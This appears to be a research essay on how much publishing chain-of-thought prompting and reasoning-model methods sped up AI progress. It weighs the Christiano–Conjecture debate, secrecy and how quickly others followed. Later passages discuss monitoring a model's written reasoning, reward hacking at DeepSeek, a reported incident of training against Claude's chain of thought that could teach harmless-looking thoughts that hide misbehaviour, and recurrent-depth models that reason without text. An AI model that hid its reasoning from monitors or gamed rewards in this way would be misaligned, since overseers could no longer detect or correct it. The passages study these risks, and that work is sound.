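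Spreading chain-of-thought prompting looks like a strong case of faster progress now being offset by slower progress later. Christiano called the lack of it a particularly bad reason for progress to be slow, because the technique was fairly obvious and needed no long preparation, so people would make up the lost ground quickly. Kojima's sentence worked as soon as somebody typed it. A company that starts late on training a reasoning model, however, still has to collect suitable questions, build the training system and run it.

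Christiano also thought that time close to the arrival of dangerous AI was worth about twice as much as time in 2023, because safety research would be more useful when researchers could study the dangerous systems themselves. By that estimate, losing a year in 2023 and regaining half a year close to that arrival would mean no net loss. He still thought faster progress in 2023 was harmful on balance, and that its effect had changed from good to bad around GPT-3. Conjecture agreed that there was a turning point but placed it around GPT-2.

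They disagreed more deeply about how much of AI's history was inevitable. Conjecture thought the field had settled on large general-purpose language models because GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew attention to scale. It thought the field could easily have taken another approach, such as dividing problems into parts and giving each part to a smaller network.

Another comment, apparently also Christiano's, estimated how much harm safety researchers do by speeding up AI, relative to the good their safety work does:

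```
harm / benefit = A × B × C
```

*A* is the share of AI researchers who work on safety, between 1% and 10%. *B* is how much they speed up AI compared with researchers who are trying to, perhaps 10%. *C* is the harm of speeding up AI by a month divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month, perhaps 10. The product is between 1% and 10%, and further corrections brought the commenter's figure down to about 1%. Most of the disagreement is over *B*, which other people in AI safety put at 100% or more. Chain of thought may help explain these high estimates, because MIRI wanted readable stories for safety research in 2021 and found a form of training that turned out to matter a great deal for capabilities. One such case can make *B* look high, though most safety projects speed up capabilities far less.

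### How much money the technique attracted

By the end of the exchange, both sides accepted that chain-of-thought prompting could have sped up AI progress by attracting investment. They disagreed about the size of the effect, and neither offered a figure.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one person thought it reasonable to credit ChatGPT, by far the most successful AI product up to then, with $10 billion of investment. With total AI investment in 2023 guessed to be $200 billion to $500 billion, ChatGPT's share would be 2% to 5%. Using Conjecture's figure of 20% annual growth in investment, that would put investment roughly 40 days to three months ahead of schedule.

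These are forum users' guesses from early 2023, and $10 billion looks small beside the sums that companies have since announced for data centres. Still, it seems very unlikely that a prompting technique attracted as much money as ChatGPT did. The technique's clearest financial effect was probably inside Google, where having the largest PaLM model write out its steps made it look like a much better return on its cost. Reasoning models later gave companies another reason to buy chips. How much of that spending to credit to the 2022 papers depends on how much they contributed to o1.

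### Who was right?

Christiano was most clearly wrong about training on chains of thought. He had asked what the significant capability increase was, and o1 turned out to be one. OpenAI got its first convincing results from training reasoning models within months of his comment, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the capability gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

In his defence, he was asking about fine-tuning, and models that merely imitated written chains, such as Flan-PaLM, improved only modestly. The large gains came from reinforcement learning, which neither side mentioned when discussing chains of thought.

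Conjecture was therefore right that training on chains of thought would matter, and had the better sense of where AI was going. But its claim about the past doesn't follow, because a technique's importance determines how much each month of delay matters, not how long the delay was. The evidence on the length of the delay mostly favours Christiano, since OpenAI and Google were working on written steps by 2021 and the hobbyists' posts were public. When Shah asked why Conjecture thought the gap had slowed progress "drastically", Conjecture described the two routes without estimating a delay.

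Conjecture's warning about obvious ideas has held up better than its example. The proposal to reward models for good written steps was published in 2021, but no company released a reasoning model for almost three years.

### Reasoning that people can read

Christiano also argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that progress on language-model agents might make AI safer, because people can read the agents' steps. An agent chooses each step by predicting what a person would do, so it would tend to avoid plans that people find unacceptable. Working in steps also lets a weaker model reach a given level of ability, and he thought weaker models were less likely to deceive their developers. MIRI had hoped for something similar from its annotated stories.

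He was cautious about acting on this. He guessed that better agents would do more good than harm, but strongly discouraged anyone from trying to make AI safer by speeding up their development. He was more confident about publishing information on what existing models can do, and made what he called a wild guess that the benefits were 5 to 10 times the harm from faster progress.

Reasoning models only partly fit Christiano's argument. He had in mind systems assembled from steps that people understand, not systems that developers optimise end to end. Reinforcement learning on final answers optimises the whole chain, since it strengthens any text that leads to the right answer, whether or not a person would approve of it. Christiano also thought in 2023 that agents might become as useful as people before they showed serious reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly).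 DeepSeek encountered reward hacking while developing R1, so it avoided learned reward models for reasoning.

In July 2025 Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argued more specifically in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that transformers need written steps as working memory for long serial reasoning. On hard enough tasks, a model therefore has to put some of its reasoning into text, where a monitor can look for signs of intent to misbehave. Ward and colleagues measured short time horizons for models working without written reasoning, which supports this argument. Korbak and colleagues called this opportunity for monitoring fragile, because further reinforcement learning could make the text harder to read and new model designs could make it unnecessary.

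Developers can also damage it by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic exposed the chain of thought of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in around 8% of training episodes. Redwood counted this as at least the second such incident at Anthropic. If the system that scores a model can see its thoughts, the model may learn to write harmless-looking ones and continue to misbehave.

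It is unclear how much credit the people who spread the technique deserve for the safety benefit. If Christiano was right that labs would have had models reason in text anyway, they deserve little credit for readable reasoning and little blame for faster progress. They could deserve more of both if, as Conjecture believed, the field might easily have taken another path.

In September 2026 the worry about new designs turned to a specific model. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth". Models with recurrent depth generally pass the text through some of the same layers several times before producing the next token. This lets them do more steps of computation without writing anything down, which weakens the original reason for having a chain of thought.

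Astra reportedly makes only limited use of the technique. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, did not know whether its reasoning was much harder to monitor than that of earlier models, but feared that OpenAI could now greatly increase the hidden part. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt worried most about a model that reasons almost entirely without text. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought laws might be needed to stop companies from competing in this direction. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had worked to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring since its first reasoning models and that this remained a core research goal.

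## How the cases compare, and how much delay secrecy could have bought

In 2023 Conjecture and Christiano were arguing about a single case, chain-of-thought prompting. Later results give it something to be compared with:

| Date | Result and finder | What it took to find | Who already knew | What publication added | Time until others used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Step-by-step dialogue (AI Dungeon players and other GPT-3 users) | A game subscription and patience | OpenAI staff, according to Christiano | Examples to copy, with no measurements | Days or weeks, among hobbyists |
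| October and November 2021 | Training on written steps (OpenAI, Google) | A large model and worked solutions | Ling and colleagues, since 2017 | Measured gains and the GSM8K problems | 3 months |
| January 2022 | Chain-of-thought prompting (Google) | Eight examples and a very large model | Hobbyists, Latitude, the scratchpad team | A name, and tests on many tasks and model sizes | 2 months |
| March 2022 | STaR (Stanford) | A free model and questions with known answers | Nye and colleagues had proposed something similar | A working way to train on a model's own reasoning | 7 months |
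| May 2022 | "Let's think step by step" (University of Tokyo) | Access to GPT-3 | Reynolds and McDonell had a similar phrase | A measured effect and a memorable sentence | Days |
| September 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | A strong base model and large-scale reinforcement learning | Only OpenAI, as far as anyone has shown | Proof that it works, and the method in outline | 10 weeks |
| January 2025 | R1 (DeepSeek) | A strong base model and a simple reward | Moonshot had a similar method | The full recipe and the weights | 4 weeks |

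The last column includes both easy and hard things to copy, since a user can copy a prompt in seconds but a company needs weeks to train a model. The ten weeks for o1 also make DeepSeek look faster at catching up than it was, because it had matched only o1-preview. A commenter on the LessWrong post *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding* pointed out that OpenAI had kept improving its own model in the meantime. The four weeks for R1 end on 18 February 2025, when Open-Reasoner-Zero released the first public data and code for a training run like R1's, according to RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*.

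How fast others followed had little to do with how hard a result was to find. OpenAI worked on reasoning for years before releasing o1, and a rival had something similar ten weeks later. Hobbyists found step-by-step prompting within two months of the GPT-3 paper, but another 18 months passed before Google published a convincing test. Developers seem to have moved fast once they had good reason to believe the effort would be worthwhile.

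### A trick, a proof and a recipe

Describing a prompting trick reveals all of it, and readers can try it immediately. A careful paper therefore mainly adds a reason to try it, which most people lacked until 2022.

With o1, OpenAI revealed little of its method but showed that a very expensive kind of training worked. GPT-3 is the best precedent for how much such a demonstration helps competitors. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3, but they hadn't realized how useful it would be or how predictably models improve as they get larger.

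Ben Cottier's best guess in *Drivers of large language model diffusion* was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% interval from 1 to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told him that colleagues had already begun building larger models but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier couldn't tell whether the push came from inside knowledge, the paper or the excitement afterwards. The excitement took off only when people began showing on Twitter what GPT-3 could do, which suggests that a usable model persuades more people than a paper does.

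Rivals probably needed even less help with o1. Researchers outside the large companies waited two years for the weights of a model like GPT-3, but only 19 weeks for those of a model like o1. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI's Latest Rivals Are Getting Help From… OpenAI* that developers found it easier to catch up with OpenAI in reasoning than in traditional language models. A company with a good base model has already done the hardest part of building a reasoning model.

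A full recipe is most useful to people who can't afford to experiment. Most large developers had already started work on reasoning models when DeepSeek published its recipe, but the recipe let university groups join in.

### What repeated discovery can show

If several people find the same thing independently, withholding one person's result should delay the discovery only a little. According to the London Review of Books, the sociologist Robert Merton thought that simultaneous discovery is the norm, and that when a discovery has only one finder, it is usually because somebody published before the others could finish.

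Surveys of ordinary research suggest the opposite. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several and puts the chance that another team is about to publish the same result at around 2% to 3%. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their finished work in a shared database before publication, the figure was 2.9%. If *p* is the chance each year that somebody else finds an abandoned idea, then:

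```
chance that nobody finds it in 20 years = (1 − p)^20
```

If the chance of someone else making a discovery is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody else makes it within 20 years is between 54% and 67%. At 10% a year, which Clancy thinks is plausible for important ideas, it falls to 12%. Many people look for results that are obviously important. Clancy thinks the fragile discoveries are the ones whose importance is clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

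Chain-of-thought prompting had some of that fragility in 2020, when hardly anyone expected much from it. Yet people found it far more often than you would expect from Clancy's figures. Latitude, Reynolds and McDonell, the scratchpad team and Wei's team each described some version of it in writing between January 2021 and January 2022.

The four discoveries were not all independent. Latitude's discovery and *Prompt Programming* came from the same circle of GPT-3 enthusiasts, and the two Google papers shared an author. Counting each pair once leaves two discoveries in 13 months, or about one every six months. This count excludes the later Tokyo paper because Kojima started from Google's result.

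The enthusiasts who found the idea had no way to take it further. If Google had said nothing, OpenAI's mathematics team would have been the most likely group to publish a convincing measurement. But OpenAI might have kept its measurement private, in which case the delay would have been longer for outsiders than for OpenAI.

For reasoning models, repeated discovery is weaker evidence. DeepSeek and Moonshot arrived at similar methods without seeing each other's papers, but both published after o1. A commenter on *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries*, another LessWrong post, notes that we can rarely tell whether a sole discoverer had competitors close behind, because news of the discovery stops them from finishing. The exception is a result that is neglected for a long time, as Mendel's work on heredity was.

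OpenAI's silence between mid-2023 and September 2024 created a short period of that kind. Some companies may have been close to a reasoning model, but people evidently did not stumble on one as they had on chain-of-thought prompting.

### How much slack the idea had

A simple model shows when a late idea delays the technology and when it doesn't. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose developers need two things and can work on both at once. One is research that turns written steps into a training method. The other is better base models, together with the engineering to train them at scale. Reasoning models arrive when the slower of the two is ready:

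```
research ready = January 2022 + research time + months the idea is late
arrival        = the later of: research ready, base models and engineering ready
```

If the research takes 18 months from January 2022, it is finished in July 2023. If base models and engineering are not ready until September 2024, the idea could have come up to 14 months later without delaying reasoning models. Losing the idea for 12 months would then cause no delay, while losing it for 20 months would delay reasoning models by six months.

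Since o1 did arrive in September 2024, at least one of the two must have been ready only then. That limits the assumptions we can vary to how long the research took and how much of the engineering had to wait for it:

| Assumption | Slack in months | Delay if the idea is 6 months late | Delay if 12 months late | Delay if 20 months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research takes 18 months | 14 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
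| Research takes 24 months | 8 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Research takes 32 months | 0 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Research takes 18 months, and 7 months of engineering must follow it | 7 | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| Research takes 18 months, and 14 months of engineering must follow it | 0 | 6 | 12 | 20 |

The first and last rows have the same dates but opposite answers. The answer depends on whether the work done between mid-2023 and September 2024 could have gone ahead without the research results.

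Jang calls prompt engineering a dead end because GPT-4 and earlier models reasoned too weakly for any wording to help much, which he blames on the mix of text they were trained on. If he is right, developers were waiting for better base models, and chain-of-thought prompting could have been published somewhat later without delaying reasoning models.

OpenAI's history, by contrast, suggests that it had little slack. The company would hardly have spent more than a year scaling up its method without the convincing results of mid-2023, so most of that work probably had to follow the research. DeepSeek had more slack. It published GRPO ten months before it released R1's base model, so the algorithm could have come some months later without delaying R1.

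A June 2026 experiment suggests that the research didn't have to wait for a very strong model. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard team pre-trained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens and tried reinforcement learning on copies saved along the way. Reinforcement learning on the copy saved after 4 billion tokens raised its GSM8K score from about 2% to 18%, though some runs on such early copies failed completely.

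The gains were smaller on the harder MATH problems. A model four times the size started with a higher score but gained no more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the small model's pre-training increased the gain substantially. So the base-model track may have depended less on size than on choosing the right text. A laboratory could have done that earlier if it had known what to look for. But Bansal and colleagues used text that other researchers had selected with the benefit of later experience, so their result doesn't show that a team in 2022 would have succeeded.

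The model's other input, how many months late the idea arrives, depends on when somebody else would have published it, not on how long Google kept quiet. The delay could be even shorter for OpenAI, because its GSM8K team was already close to the idea. So even with no slack, withholding the January 2022 paper would probably have delayed OpenAI by a few months at most.

The two tracks also overlap, because developers used step-by-step solutions to train better base models. If base models had come three months later without Google's paper, reasoning models would have been at least three months late even in the table's first row, where the idea itself is only six months late.

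### Who could have kept the secret

As long as anybody with a game subscription could use GPT-3, nobody could have kept the prompting trick secret for long. Google could have withheld its measurements, but it had no control over 4chan users, Latitude or a student in Tokyo.

OpenAI could have caused a longer delay in 2020 by not letting outsiders use GPT-3. Cottier estimates that GPT-3 appeared about 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, with a 90% interval from 5 to 17 months, mainly because OpenAI was willing to spend more on computing than others. Keeping the model private might have postponed the hobbyists' discovery by about as long. But OpenAI's staff would still have had access to the model and, if Christiano is right, they already had the idea.

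OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months, by Cottier's estimate. A staff member later described this as something the company could do about the risks of advanced AI, but added, "it's months, it doesn't really count."

OpenAI's silence about reasoning models lasted longer and worked better. Cottier thought that the most a developer can do without coordination is hide a model's existence, and he doubted that this always succeeds. A 2020 magazine article apparently described DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, 11 months before the company announced it. The existence of Q* leaked too, but OpenAI kept its lead, probably because outsiders didn't know how well the method worked.

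Longer silence about o1 would mainly have changed who had reasoning models, because OpenAI already had the technology and secrecy could only have delayed everyone else. If the announcement sped up DeepSeek as much as Cottier thinks GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google, DeepSeek's preview would have come out around May 2025 without it, instead of November 2024. Cottier's full interval gives a range from December 2024 to May 2026. To gain that time, OpenAI would have had to give up selling o1, though this would also have protected the model from distillation. Fortune quotes David Sacks predicting that leading American companies would soon try to prevent distillation.

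If Google had not published in 2022, the effect would have been different, with research on reasoning shifting towards companies that had their own large models. This is because the groups that relied most directly on the January paper were at universities, in Stanford and Tokyo. Google might have gained little from the extra head start, since its own reasoning model came so late.

A company also can't control what its competitors publish. OpenAI hid o1's training method, and four months later DeepSeek published its own. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had stressed openness in both interviews described in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, and in the later one he wanted to prove to other Chinese engineers that domestic teams could produce "hardcore innovation". Publishing a method that OpenAI kept secret was a good way to do that.
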